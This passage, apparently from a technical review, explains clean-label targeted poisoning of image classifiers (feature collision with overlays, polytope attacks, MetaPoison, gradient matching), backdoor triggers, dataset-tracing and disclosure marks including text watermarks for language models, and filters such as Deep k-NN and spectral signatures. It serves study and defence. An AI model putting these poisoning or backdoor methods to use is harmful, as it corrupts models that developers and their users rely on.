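where f(t) is again the target's list of feature coordinates. The weights c₁ to cₖ can't be negative and must add up to 1. The attacker adds up this quantity over several stand-in networks, and dividing by ‖f(t)‖² keeps a network with large feature values from dominating the sum. The procedure alternates between finding the best weights for the current poisons and changing the poisons' pixels slightly to bring the average closer to the target. No pixel value may move more than 25.5 out of 255 from its base image.

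All the weighted averages of a set of points together form a shape called a convex polytope. For two points, it is the line segment between them. Suppose two poisoned frogs have the coordinates (0, 0) and (4, 2), and the target airplane has the coordinates (1, 0.5). Then

0.75 × (0, 0) + 0.25 × (4, 2) = (1, 0.5)

and the airplane lies on the segment, although neither frog is on top of it. Now suppose the last layer learns to label both frogs correctly, giving them "frog" scores of 1 and 5, where any positive score means "frog". The score is linear in the coordinates, so the airplane's score must be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2, and the network labels it "frog" too. A flat boundary can't have both ends of a segment on one side and a point between them on the other.

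Zhu and colleagues prove this for any number of poisons. A linear classifier that puts all the poisons in one class also puts every point of their polytope in that class. The proof covers only the last layer, and only while the features stay fixed. In end-to-end training, the lower layers can move the airplane off the segment. This is consistent with their experiments, where almost all warm-start attacks failed until the poisons surrounded the target in several layers.

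The convex polytope paper's complaint about the watermark isn't based on a like-for-like comparison. Its experiment placed five poisons among 500 pictures, or 1% of the data, while the 2018 attack used 0.1%. Schwarzschild and colleagues add that the comparison with feature collision was uneven because convex polytope had a hard limit on pixel changes and feature collision had only a penalty.

### Holding the target at the centre

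Zhu and colleagues describe feature collision as the special case of their attack in which all the weights are equal. This is not quite right, since equal weights only require the poisons' average to match the target, whereas feature collision requires each poison to match it. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, built an attack on the equal-weight condition:

‖f(t) − (f(x₁) + … + f(xₖ))/k‖² / ‖f(t)‖²

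They saw a weakness in convex polytope. Once the target is just inside the polytope, the attack's objective is zero, so nothing moves the target further from the edge. A small difference between the stand-in network and the victim's network can then leave the target outside. In the example above, the two frogs average (2, 1), so the new objective is not zero. The attacker would have to move the frogs, for example to (−1, −0.5) and (3, 1.5), which puts the airplane at the midpoint.

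The convex polytope attack found uneven weights. By a standard measure of evenness, its five poisons contributed about as much as 3.2 equally weighted ones would. Aghakhani and colleagues also tried nine other sets of fixed weights, and the more even sets generally succeeded more often. This supports their view that centring the target helps, in addition to any benefit from fixing the weights in advance.

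In a repeat of Zhu and colleagues' warm-start test, bullseye polytope's average success rate over eight networks was 18 percentage points higher than convex polytope's. The gap grew to 27 points when each poison's features were averaged over three passes with random parts of the network switched off. Both attacks ran for 1,500 rounds, whereas Zhu and colleagues had allowed up to 4,000, so some of the gap may reflect faster progress rather than better final poisons.

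Bullseye polytope can also target an object instead of a single picture. Aghakhani and colleagues replaced the target's features with the average features of several photographs of the same car, taken from different angles. With frozen layers and five photographs, the attack succeeded on about half of the car's unseen views, over 16 percentage points more than with one photograph and the same number of poisons, five. With a warm start, the gain was 12 points. Averaging makes the attack less dependent on an exact image, the weakness that made the rebuilt watermark attack fail on mirrored targets. Overlays have no obvious equivalent to this averaging, since blending in five views at once would produce a blur.

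### Looking ahead through training

The polytope attacks need a trained feature space to arrange the poisons in, and a victim who trains from scratch will build a new one. An attacker with unlimited computing power could avoid this problem by training a network to the end on a set of poisons, seeing how it labels the airplane, and working out how each poison's pixels should change. Tracing the effect of a pixel through tens of thousands of training steps is impractical, so in MetaPoison Huang and colleagues simulate only two:

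θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L(θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L(θ₁)

θ₀ stands for the network's current weights, L for its error on training data that include the correctly labelled poisons, ∇L for the gradient of that error, and α for the learning rate. After the two steps, the attacker measures how far the network is from labelling the airplane "frog". The poisons' pixels influenced θ₁ and θ₂, so the attacker can calculate which pixel changes would have brought the network closer to that label, and then adjusts the pixels slightly in that direction.

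Poisons made with one network worked only on the weights that network had at the time. Huang and colleagues therefore average over 24 networks at different stages, from untrained to 23 epochs of training, so the poisons have to push many different networks towards the same mistake. After each of 60 rounds, every network trains for another epoch, and any network that reaches the epoch limit starts again from new random weights.

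For the main test, Huang and colleagues altered 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 pictures, and trained three kinds of network from scratch. They attacked ten targets in each of two pairs of classes and trained six networks per target. The success rate ranged from 40% to 90%, depending on the network and the pair. Feature collision never succeeded in the same test, however many poisons they used.

These networks were trained without data augmentation. In a separate test on the smallest network, random crops and flips lowered MetaPoison's success rate from 95% to 76%. The poisons also worked on other network designs, but unevenly. Those made on ResNet20 succeeded 85% of the time on VGG13, an older design without shortcut connections, while those made on VGG13 succeeded only 26% of the time on ResNet20.

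Huang and colleagues also ran MetaPoison in the 2018 warm-start setting, with and without a 30% overlay. MetaPoison reached 100% success with about 25 poisons, while the original watermark attack had reached about 60% with 50. This is the most direct comparison between a later attack and the watermark, but the 60% figure may understate the original attack, since Schwarzschild and colleagues reached 92% when they rebuilt it.

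### Matching the direction of training

Gradient matching, the method of Geiping and colleagues, replaces MetaPoison's simulated steps with a condition on the gradient. The gradients of the correctly labelled poisons have to add up to one that points the same way as the gradient of the airplane with the label "frog". Write g for the gradient of the mislabelled airplane and p for the sum of the poisons' gradients. The attacker then minimises

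1 − (g · p) / (‖g‖ ‖p‖)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

A network with only two weights is enough to show how the poisons divide the work. Let g be (3, 4), and let two poisoned frogs have the gradients (2, 0) and (−0.5, 2). Separately, their cosines with g are 0.60 and 0.63, so each points only roughly the right way. Their sum is (1.5, 2), exactly half of g, which gives a cosine of 1 and an objective of zero. A training step at a learning rate of 0.01 that follows this sum lowers the error on the mislabelled airplane by about

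0.01 × (3 × 1.5 + 4 × 2) = 0.125

although the airplane is nowhere in the training data.

Geiping and colleagues chose cosine similarity, which ignores gradient length, because gradient lengths vary greatly during training and matching both length and direction at every stage would be infeasible. They prove that if the training gradient keeps pointing partly in the attacker's direction and the steps are small enough, each step makes the target's misclassification more likely. The first condition might not hold, because the attacker aligns the gradients for only one set of weights, taken from a network trained on clean data. However, their measurements suggest that the alignment extends to other weights. In a poisoned ResNet-18, the average cosine stayed positive throughout training, while in a clean one it turned negative after the first phase.

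Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of runs with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and pixel changes of up to 16 out of 255. The runs used ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch with augmentation. In the same comparison, MetaPoison succeeded in 42.5% of runs and bullseye polytope in 3.75%. Gradient matching also worked on ImageNet, which has over a million training pictures. A newly trained ResNet-18 misclassified the target 80% of the time with only 0.05% of the pictures poisoned and pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255.

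Schwarzschild and colleagues found a much lower success rate, 26%, in their from-scratch benchmark on CIFAR-10. Geiping and colleagues got about 30% when they ran the benchmark, and their breakdown by network explains much of the gap. The attack succeeded in 45% of trials on ResNet-18, the network used to make the poisons, but in only 8% on VGG11. Making the poisons with six stand-in networks of three designs raised the VGG11 figure to 35% and the average to 41%. The benchmark also lowers the permitted pixel change from 16 to 8, which probably accounts for some of the drop from 90% to 45% on ResNet-18. Even so, no other attack in the benchmark's from-scratch test on CIFAR-10 exceeded 3%.

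The ranking changes on TinyImageNet, where bullseye polytope succeeded in 44% of trials and gradient matching in 32%, a difference of three successes with 25 trials each. Bullseye polytope's success is surprising because it was designed for pretrained networks. In new TinyImageNet tests on a VGG16 network, Xu and colleagues also found that it worked, succeeding in 34% to 75% of runs, depending on the targets and the attacker's class, with only 0.05% of the data poisoned.

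This may be partly because the victim in the TinyImageNet benchmark had the same design as the attacker's network, whereas the CIFAR-10 figure is an average over three designs. That can't be the whole explanation, though. Xu and colleagues also tested bullseye polytope on CIFAR-10 with VGG13, and it almost always failed except on pictures that clean networks already tended to get wrong.

### Comparison with the watermark

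The attacks differ in what connects the poisons and in the kinds of training they have survived. The pixel limits and costs below come from each attack's main experiments.

| Attack | What the poisons share | Training it has survived | Largest pixel change, out of 255 | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark with feature collision | The target's pixels at 30%, and its features | Warm start, mainly on a small network | No limit; the overlay alone can reach 77 | Up to 12,000 rounds per poison |
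| Convex polytope | A weighted average that matches the target's features | Frozen layers; warm start if it covers several layers | 25.5 | About 17 GPU-hours for 5 poisons |
| Bullseye polytope | A plain average that matches the target's features | The same, and from scratch on TinyImageNet | 25.5 | About 47 minutes for 5 poisons |
| MetaPoison | A joint effect on the target after two training steps | Warm start and from scratch | 8, plus a slight shift in colour | About 6 GPU-hours for 500 poisons |
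| Gradient matching | A combined gradient that points the attacker's way | From scratch, including ImageNet | 8 to 16 | Under 4 GPU-hours for ImageNet |

The later poisons can still be visible despite their smaller pixel limits. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a convex polytope poison made from an airplane picture and call it extremely noisy. The noise may have been avoidable, because bullseye polytope with frozen layers succeeded almost as often at a pixel limit of about 13 (40%) as at 25.5 (42.5%). Lowering a watermark's opacity, by contrast, weakens the attack.

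The later attacks should also be harder to spot when an auditor sees the poisons together. With the made-up numbers used earlier for frog pictures, averaging 50 watermarked poisons leaves a shift of 15 levels against noise of about 6. If no pixel changes by more than 8 levels, the average can't shift by more than 8, and the noise from averaging 50 almost intact frog pictures is about 8.5. The shift reaches 8 only if every poison changes the pixel by the full 8 levels in the same direction, which neither MetaPoison nor gradient matching requires. The auditor also has no reason to expect the average to look like the target.

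The collision step is fast compared with the alternatives, and blending in the target adds almost no time. Xu and colleagues timed three of the attacks on an NVIDIA 4090 graphics processor. One attack took 40 seconds with feature collision, 100 seconds with bullseye polytope and more than an hour with convex polytope, which is slow because it has to search for new weights in every round. They left convex polytope out of their study because of its running time.

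The compute figures in the table come from different tasks and machines, so they can't be used to rank MetaPoison against gradient matching. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison needs as much computing as nearly 8,900 epochs of ordinary training, and that poisoning ImageNet with it would take more than 500 GPU-days on their hardware. Gradient matching needs only one trained network, which an attacker can download, and it computes gradients only for the target and the poisons. An attacker can therefore use it on datasets that are impractical to poison with MetaPoison.

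### Replacement or a different problem

The polytope attacks mainly address a different problem from the watermark. Zhu and colleagues wanted poisons that work on a network the attacker has never seen, while the 2018 attacker knew the starting weights exactly. Matching the target's features with an average of the poisons' features tolerates differences between networks better than matching them with each poison separately. To survive end-to-end training, the poisons also had to match the target at several layers. This partly replaces the overlay by tying the poisons to the target below the last layer.

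MetaPoison is the strongest candidate to have replaced the watermark, because it did better in the watermark's own setting and also worked on networks trained from scratch. Gradient matching made attacks on such networks computationally practical, but Geiping and colleagues did not compare it with an intact watermark because they considered superimposed targets easy to detect. Their results show that an attacker can do without the overlay, but not how well the overlay would have done in the same tests.

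Xu and colleagues used gradient matching to attack pictures of dogs on ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch. When they cut the poisons from 500 to 50, the success rate fell from 96% to 26% for dogs that clean networks classified consistently, and from 99% to 66% for dogs that clean networks often got wrong. The second group may include some dogs that a clean network would have put in the attacker's class anyway. In 2018, the watermark attack succeeded on 53% to 60% of targets with 50 poisons. This rough comparison doesn't clearly show that gradient matching needs fewer poisons, but it was tested on a larger network with random starting weights and didn't use the overlay.

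Researchers still used these methods as standard tests in 2026. Xu and colleagues use gradient matching for most of their from-scratch experiments. Han and colleagues choose feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching to represent clean-label targeted attacks, and describe feature collision purely as a match in feature space. Comparisons still commonly include the collision step of the 2018 attack, but now largely omit the overlay that made it work in end-to-end training.

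## Other marks placed in training data

Shafahi and colleagues call their overlay a watermark, but the word usually means a mark that identifies where something came from, such as a photographer's name across a picture. People also put marks into training data to plant backdoors, to find out who trained on the data, or to warn users that the data contain poisons. These marks can look much alike in a single picture, but they differ in who places them, what they encode, whether they have to appear in the trained network's inputs, and who should be able to detect them.

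| Mark | Who places it | What it encodes | Needed at test time | Who should detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target overlay | An attacker | The picture that the attacker wants misclassified | No, the target stays unaltered | Nobody |
| Trigger | An attacker | A pattern tied to the attacker's label | Yes, in every input the attacker wants misclassified | Nobody |
| Tracing mark | The owner of the data | A secret that the owner chose at random | Only in some tests | The owner, in the trained model |
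| Disclosure mark | The poisoner or a third party | The fact that the picture is poisoned | No | Users with a key, in the data |

### Marks that act as triggers

A trigger doesn't have to resemble anything the network will classify, so an attacker can choose a pattern that is easy to learn and hard to notice. In *Checkerboard* (2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues looked for the small, fixed change that stands out most from ordinary photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so they favoured patterns in which neighbours differ as much as possible. Under their simple model of natural images, the exact solution is a checkerboard of pixels made alternately slightly brighter and slightly darker. The attacker can find this pattern without a stand-in network, and the poisons keep their correct labels.

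With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures (0.04% of the training set) and pixel changes of at most 10 out of 255, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch gave the attacker's label to 95.7% of test pictures with the pattern. Networks trained on clean data did so at most 5.2% of the time. The 2018 attack used larger pixel changes, more poisons and a warm start. The difference is probably because clean data almost never contain the pattern, so nothing counteracts it, as with trigger phrases in text.

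The poisoning rate looks low partly because it is measured against the whole training set. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Yang and colleagues poisoned 0.4% of the training set and the attack succeeded 83.8% of the time, but those 520 pictures made up 40% of the attacker's chosen class. The attack was weaker on transformers, a different family of networks. With 20 poisons, it succeeded 50% and 36% of the time on the two they trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Their solution is exact only for their formula, and they acknowledge that it doesn't prove that a checkerboard gives the highest success rate after training.

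An existing watermark can also serve as the trigger. AudioSeal is a neural network that adds a barely audible signal to a recording so that software can recognise the recording later, even after compression or added noise. *Bloodroot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) added this signal to 1% of the recordings used to train speech models and relabelled them with the attacker's class, for example the keyword "left". The trained models gave the attacker's label to 95% to 97% of keyword recordings with the signal, and to 90% to 99% of those in a speaker identification test. With half as many poisoned recordings, the success rate on the smaller keyword set fell to about 50%.

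The signal kept some of the robustness its designers had built in. A filter that removes high frequencies cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 45%, and an ultrasonic trigger's from 97% to 1%. A version that the researchers fine-tuned for the attack kept a 53% success rate.

*Bloodroot* exaggerates when it describes its poisons as indistinguishable from clean data. With the AudioSeal signal amplified five times, the poisons scored about 3.0 on a measure of perceived speech quality that goes up to about 4.5. That was better than the competing triggers, which scored between 1.1 and 2.5 on the same recordings. The false labels are easier to notice, because anyone who plays a recording of "yes" labelled "left" can hear the mismatch. These results show that a network can learn an audio watermark when false labels reinforce it, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when an owner watermarks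 correctly labelled recordings at normal strength.

### Marks that trace the use of data

To prove that somebody trained a model on their dataset, an owner needs a mark that changes the model in a recognisable way. An ordinary image watermark probably won't do this. *Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) argues that training ignores such marks unless they help to predict the label.

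Their own marks are designed to help. The owner chooses a random direction u in feature space for each class, then makes small pixel changes that move some of the class's pictures in that direction. If φ(x) is the list of features of a picture x, the marked picture has features close to

φ(x) + αu

where α is the strength of the mark. The labels stay correct. During training, the last layer builds its weights for the class, w, out of the features of the class's pictures, so w tilts slightly towards u.

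To test a suspect model, the owner measures the cosine of the angle between w and u. If the model never trained on marked pictures, the direction of u is random relative to w, so in d dimensions the cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. With 512 dimensions the standard deviation is about 0.044, so a cosine of 0.2 would be about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean. The owner converts the cosine for each class into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model had not used the marked data, and then combines the p-values.

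A network trained from scratch builds its own feature space, so the owner's directions don't carry over to it. Sablayrolles and colleagues use clean pictures to estimate how coordinates translate between the owner's network and the new one. When they marked 1% of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with random crops, the test gave a p-value of about 0.0001, and accuracy hardly changed.

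Random crops helped detection. With a fixed central crop, the p-value at the same 1% was about 0.2, too high to count as evidence. Sablayrolles and colleagues suggest that cropping makes the pictures more varied while the mark stays the same, so the network relies on the mark more. They also allowed for crops when they made the marks. The rebuilt watermark attack, which did not allow for them, lost about half its success with augmentation and normalisation.

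The method is harder to use when the owner can see the model's scores but not its weights. Comparing the model's errors on marked and unmarked pictures worked only when at least 20% of the training data carried the mark. The owner can also train a second network to imitate the suspect model's scores and then test the copy's weights. This test gave a p-value below 0.001 when 2% of the data carried the mark, but the owner has to query the suspect model many times to make the copy.

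A trigger would be easier to test from outside, but it can be poor evidence. Sablayrolles and colleagues blended a pattern of random noise into correctly labelled pictures of one class. The trained network was more confident about pictures with the pattern in about 90% of cases, but any other noise of the same type had the same effect. An owner therefore couldn't use the response to show that the network had trained on that particular pattern.

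#### Targeted poisoning as a tracing method

*Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) avoids both problems with a method that closely resembles the 2018 attack. The owner generates several pictures of random noise and gives each one a random label, and these pairs serve as secret keys. The owner then alters correctly labelled pictures by gradient matching, so that a network trained on them will assign the secret labels to the noise pictures. Each noise picture serves as a target, which the owner keeps out of the training set and shows unaltered to the finished model.

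The test needs only the model's top guesses. Suppose there are 10 keys and 1,000 classes, and the model lists the secret label among its top 10 guesses for 3 of the keys. An unrelated model has a 1% chance with each key, so it would get three or more hits about once in 9,000 tries. This assumes that the labels are random. In their experiments, Bouaziz and colleagues made 20 keys and kept the 10 that did best by the measure they used to craft the marks, which could make the odds slightly less exact.

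They also tried blending the noise pictures into the training pictures at 20% opacity, the same operation as the target overlay. They report that gradient matching was more effective. This is one of the few comparisons between blending and a later method in networks trained with modern routines, but they tested blending without a collision step and with targets that belong to no real class.

#### Proving use from text alone

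Text has fewer places to hide a mark, but the owner can still run the same kind of test. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) uses 250 secret, randomly chosen pairs of common words. A language model edits the dataset, without changing its meaning, so that the two words in each pair appear in the same example more often. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it for 20,000 new examples and checks whether the paired words appear together unusually often.

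The owner compares the secret pairs with all the pairs they could have chosen but didn't. If 5% of all possible pairs pass a threshold in the model's output, about 12 or 13 of the 250 secret pairs should pass it by chance, and 25 would be very suspicious. Because the owner drew the secret list at random, its pairs can stand out only by luck if the model wasn't trained on the marked text. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang prove that the rate of false accusations therefore stays below whatever level the owner sets, for any model and any training method.

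They fine-tuned four language models on each of three marked datasets, with five runs per combination, and detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs at the 5% level. When only 0.7% of the training text was marked, the typical result was still significant for the two larger models but not for the two smaller ones. They did not test pre-training, the much longer first stage of training. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes a method for that stage inspired by *Data Taggants*.

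*Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026) tests the hypothesis that none of the training samples carry the owner's mark. A significant result suggests that some marked text reached the model. It doesn't show how much of the dataset the developer used, or whether the developer took it from the owner or from somebody else's copy.

### Marks that disclose poisoning

Some people poison data to protect it. An artist may alter pictures so that a model trained on them works badly, and a company may publish a dataset that only approved users can train on successfully. An approved user who doesn't know about the poisons could waste a training run or accuse the owner of an attack. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) proposes a second mark that lets such users recognise poisoned pictures. This mark doesn't need to survive training, because users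 check the pictures before they train.

The key is a list of numbers, one for each pixel value. The user multiplies each pixel value by the matching number and adds up the results. A high total means that the picture carries the mark. The mark raises the total by shifting q of the pixel values slightly, up where the key's number is positive and down where it is negative. If each shift is ε on a scale from 0 to 1, the total rises by q × ε.

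Zhu, Yu and Gao compare two ways of adding the mark. A third party can add it after the poisoning, so the two changes add up. Or the poisoner can add it during the poisoning, by reserving some pixel values for the mark and using the rest for the poison. This makes the total change to any pixel value smaller and keeps the poison from interfering with the mark, but the poison can change fewer pixel values.

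Detection provably works with high probability if the mark is long enough. For a mark added after poisoning, the required length q grows in proportion to √d/ε, where d is the number of pixel values in the picture. For a mark added during poisoning, q grows in proportion to 1/ε² and doesn't depend on the picture's size. The poison also provably keeps working in large datasets of large pictures, provided that a mark added during poisoning isn't too long.

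These guarantees are loose for small pictures. With shifts of 16 out of 255 and one key for the whole dataset, the formula for marking after poisoning requires about 4,300 pixel values to cover 90% of the pictures, but a CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it requires about 30,000 of the roughly 150,000 values, which is feasible. The formula for marking during poisoning requires about 2,600 values for either size, which would leave only about 470 values for the poison in a CIFAR-10 picture.

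Detection worked with much shorter marks in practice. Zhu, Yu and Gao don't report the share of poisons caught at a fixed rate of false alarms. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked picture scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. These are their results for Narcissus, the clean-label backdoor, on CIFAR-10:

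| Pixel values in the mark | AUROC, marked after | Attack success | AUROC, marked during | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 93% | 0.93 | 91% |
| 500 | 0.95 | 93% | 0.997 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 92% | 0.999 | 92% |
| 2,000 | 1.000 | 90% | 1.000 | 22% |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 90% | 1.000 | 10% |

A mark of 500 to 1,000 values added during poisoning can be detected almost perfectly and leaves the attack intact, but a longer one destroys the poison. The same happened with poisons designed to make data useless for training. They held a network's accuracy to about 11%, but it recovered to 89% when the mark took up 2,500 values. Adding the mark after poisoning interferes less with the attack but can still weaken it. The longest mark reduced another backdoor's success rate from 96% to 75%.

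Zhu, Yu and Gao tested backdoors and poisons that lower overall accuracy, but not targeted attacks. A target overlay changes nearly every pixel value, so reserving some values for a disclosure mark would leave gaps in the overlay. Adding the mark after the overlay looks more practical, although an attacker who hides a target in somebody else's data has no reason to disclose anything.

### Hard cases

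A mark meant for tracing can work in the same way as a trigger. *X-Mark* (2026) describes a mark that the owner of a medical dataset adds to some images without changing their labels. To test a suspect model, the owner adds the mark to images from other classes and checks whether the model misclassifies them. Anyone who learned how to produce the mark could presumably make the model misclassify a scan. The keys in *Data Taggants* carry less of this risk because they affect the model's answers to meaningless noise. Specialists classify such marks differently. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, classifies trigger-based marks in text datasets as model watermarking.

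A watermark meant to identify machine-written text can also show that a model was trained on that text. Some companies slightly bias the word choices of their language models so that software can recognise the output. If another developer trains a model on this output, the new model picks up some of the bias. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a test can detect this trace from the new model's output alone if at least 10% of its fine-tuning data was watermarked.

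A stock-photo logo is harder to categorize. Suppose an agency prints its logo on every picture it sells, and a dataset happens to get most of its truck pictures, but few of its other pictures, from that agency. The logo helps predict the label "truck", so a network may learn to use it. The network could then classify the agency's picture of a car as a truck.

The agency placed the logo to identify itself to human viewers, so it is a watermark in the everyday sense. It isn't a target overlay, because it contains no picture that anyone wants misclassified. It affects the network as a trigger does, but nobody planted it for that purpose, and researchers would usually call it a spurious correlation, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without having any real connection to it. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang use the same term for the word pairs they introduce deliberately. They choose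 the pairs at random and in secret, so they can calculate how often a model not trained on the marked data would show the same pattern. The agency can't calculate this for its logo, which also appears on thousands of pictures outside the dataset.

An attacker who noticed the network's mistake could use the logo as a trigger by pasting it onto a picture of a car, without having poisoned the training data. If the logo had been equally common in every class, it would not have helped predict the label, and the network would have been unlikely to learn it.

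## How defenders find the poisons

Defenders can detect feature collision by comparing each picture's label with those of its nearest neighbours in feature space. To affect an airplane target, a poisoned frog has to lie next to it, among the other airplanes, but it is still labelled "frog", so almost all of its neighbours have a different label.

### A vote among neighbours

Peri and colleagues built a filter on this idea and called it Deep k-NN, after the "k nearest neighbours" method. It works in four steps:

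1. Run every training picture through an already trained network and record its feature coordinates.
2. For each picture, find the k other pictures with the closest coordinates. The defender chooses k.
3. Count the labels of those neighbours.
4. Remove the picture if its own label is not the most common one among them.

The developer then trains on the pictures that are left.

Suppose an attacker has placed two poisoned frogs next to the target airplane, and the defender sets k to 3. Each poison's nearest neighbours are the other poison and two ordinary airplanes. "Airplane" wins the vote by two to one, so the filter removes both poisons. An ordinary frog's three nearest neighbours are all frogs, so the filter keeps it. If k were 1, the filter would check only the nearest neighbour, which could be the other poison, and it might then keep both.

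In general, k should be more than twice the number of poisons. With 50 poisons, at most 49 of a poison's neighbours are other poisons. If k is 101, at least 52 neighbours are clean pictures, so the poisons can't form a majority. Their label could still be the most common if the clean neighbours were divided between classes, for example 27 airplanes and 25 birds. Peri and colleagues did not run into this problem, because neighbourhoods in their networks usually contained only two classes.

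The defender doesn't know how many poisons there are, but a large enough k usually works anyway. Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to between one and two times the number of pictures per class. With a much smaller k, a tight group of poisons can look like an ordinary group of frogs. With a larger k, the neighbourhood extends beyond the picture's own class, and the filter removes ordinary pictures too. In tests with five convex polytope poisons among 500 pictures, the filter was almost fully effective at a k of 10, and the trained network's accuracy fell sharply once k exceeded 200.

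### The test on watermarked poisons

Peri and colleagues also tested the filter on the 2018 attack with its overlay. They made 16 sets of 50 poisons for the small AlexNet and used only sets that had fooled an undefended network. They set k to 5,000, the number of CIFAR-10 pictures in each class, and compared Deep k-NN with three simpler filters:

- Distance from the class centre removes the 1% of each class whose features lie farthest from the class average.
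- A one-class SVM draws a boundary around the bulk of a class's features and removes the pictures outside it.
- Random removal serves as a control.

| Filter | Poisons removed, of 800 | Clean pictures removed | Attacks stopped, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 | 0.6% | 16 |
| Distance from the class centre | 395 | 1.0% | 8 |
| One-class SVM | 168 | 1.0% | 6 |
| Random removal | 84 | 10% | 2 |

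Test accuracy was 74.5% or 74.6% with every filter. Sixteen successes in 16 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 83%, but given the number of poisons removed, there is little doubt that the filter works in this setting.

The 0.6% of clean pictures removed is about 300 of 50,000, so only about one removed picture in seven was a poison. Losing so few clean pictures does little harm to training, but removal is weak evidence that a particular picture is malicious. The removed pictures would still make a useful shortlist. If the clean ones were spread evenly over the ten classes, about 30 would be frogs, fewer than the 50 poisons. Averaging the removed frogs might then make the airplane visible.

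The result for distance from the class centre shows why the neighbours' labels help. The filter removed 50 frogs from each set, which could have included every poison, but only about half of them were poisons. The rest were ordinary frogs that lay farther from the centre than the poisons it missed. A network with 74.5% accuracy places many ordinary frogs in odd positions, so being far from other frogs is much less distinctive than being surrounded by thousands of airplanes.

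Filtering by distance from the centre worked far better on convex polytope poisons, removing 509 of 510, which surprised Peri and colleagues. One reason may be that the filter removed 10% of each class's 50 pictures, or five, which was also the number of poisons. The networks were also more accurate, so their classes were probably more compact.

Aghakhani and colleagues showed that this result is fragile. They used frozen layers and 500 training pictures, with 50 in each class. Against 25 bullseye polytope poisons, discarding 40% of the whole dataset with the centre-distance filter lowered the attack's success rate only from 75% to 70%. When half of a class is poisoned, the poisons also shift the class's centre towards themselves.

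Deep k-NN worked better in the same study. With ten poisons, bullseye polytope succeeded 58% of the time without a defence, 31% when k was 8, and almost never when k was 22. This fits the rule that k should be more than twice the number of poisons. At the highest setting, the filter removed about 31 pictures, roughly a third of them poisons.

It failed when the poisons outnumbered the training pictures of the target's class, because even a neighbourhood that included every airplane then had too few of them to win the vote. Peri and colleagues had seen a milder form of this problem. Their filter became less effective when the target's class had less than about 70% as many pictures as the others, and they largely solved this by duplicating pictures from the smaller class until all classes were the same size.

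Copying can't help when the network has no class for the target. Aghakhani and colleagues tried to make networks with no flower class classify pictures of flowers as ships. A k of 50 stopped the attack on ordinary CIFAR-10 targets but left a 66% success rate on the flowers. Stopping the flower attack completely took a k above 150, which also removed 45 clean pictures. The same problem could arise when a face recognition system sees an intruder, since it has no training pictures of strangers.

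### When the network has already trained on the poisons

All these tests of Deep k-NN used features from networks trained only on clean data. In the watermark test, the defender used the same network that the attacker had used to make the poisons, so the poisons' features were exactly where the attacker had put them.

A developer who runs the Deep k-NN filter after retraining would probably miss the poisons. The retraining that makes the attack succeed also moves the poisons into the frog region, as the 2018 plots showed. Most of a poison's neighbours would then be frogs, so the vote would match its label and the filter would keep it. Peri and colleagues did not test this case, but it follows from how the filter works.

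With a warm start, the developer can avoid this problem by keeping the weights from before the update and using them to filter new data. The watermark is known to work in this setting, so Deep k-NN is a good defence against the original attack. However, the defence depends on the quality of the old weights. If poisons were already present in an earlier round of training, the old network may have adapted to them.

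Training from scratch is harder to protect because there is no earlier network. The developer could borrow one trained on other data, but the attacker's collision step targeted different weights. In the borrowed network, a frog image with a 30% overlay might lie among the other frogs. Deep k-NN would then keep it, although it might still affect the network the developer trains.

In the convex polytope test, Peri and colleagues removed all 510 poisons across eight network designs, even though the attacker did not know the weights of any victim's network. This offers some reassurance, but each victim's network had first trained on clean pictures, and the test included only attacks that had succeeded against it. The poisons in those attacks were probably near the target in the victim's features, where the filter could find them.

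### A shared direction within one class

Some filters, designed for a network that has already trained on suspicious data, search within a single class for a group of pictures that differ from the rest in the same way. A shared overlay seems easy for them to detect, since every poisoned frog picture contains the same airplane in the same place.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed the best-known filter of this kind. The developer trains a network on all the data and computes the features of every picture in a class. The next step is to find the direction v in which those features vary most. Each picture x then gets the score

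((f(x) − m) · v)²

where f(x) is the picture's list of features and m is the class average. The score is high if the picture lies far from the average along v. The developer removes the pictures with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisons expected, and trains a new network on the rest.

This differs from measuring distance. Suppose, for example, that the class average is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8). A picture at (5, 5) differs from the average by (3, 4), so its score is (3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8)² = 25. A picture at (6, −2) differs by (4, −3), so its score is (4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8)² = 0. Both pictures are five units from the average, but only the first differs from it in the suspicious direction.

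Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 backdoors with small triggers and false labels. In their ResNet tests, the filter missed at most 7 of the 500 poisons added to a class of 5,000 pictures. When they added 250, it missed between 0 and 57. After retraining, the networks responded to the trigger about as rarely as clean networks did.

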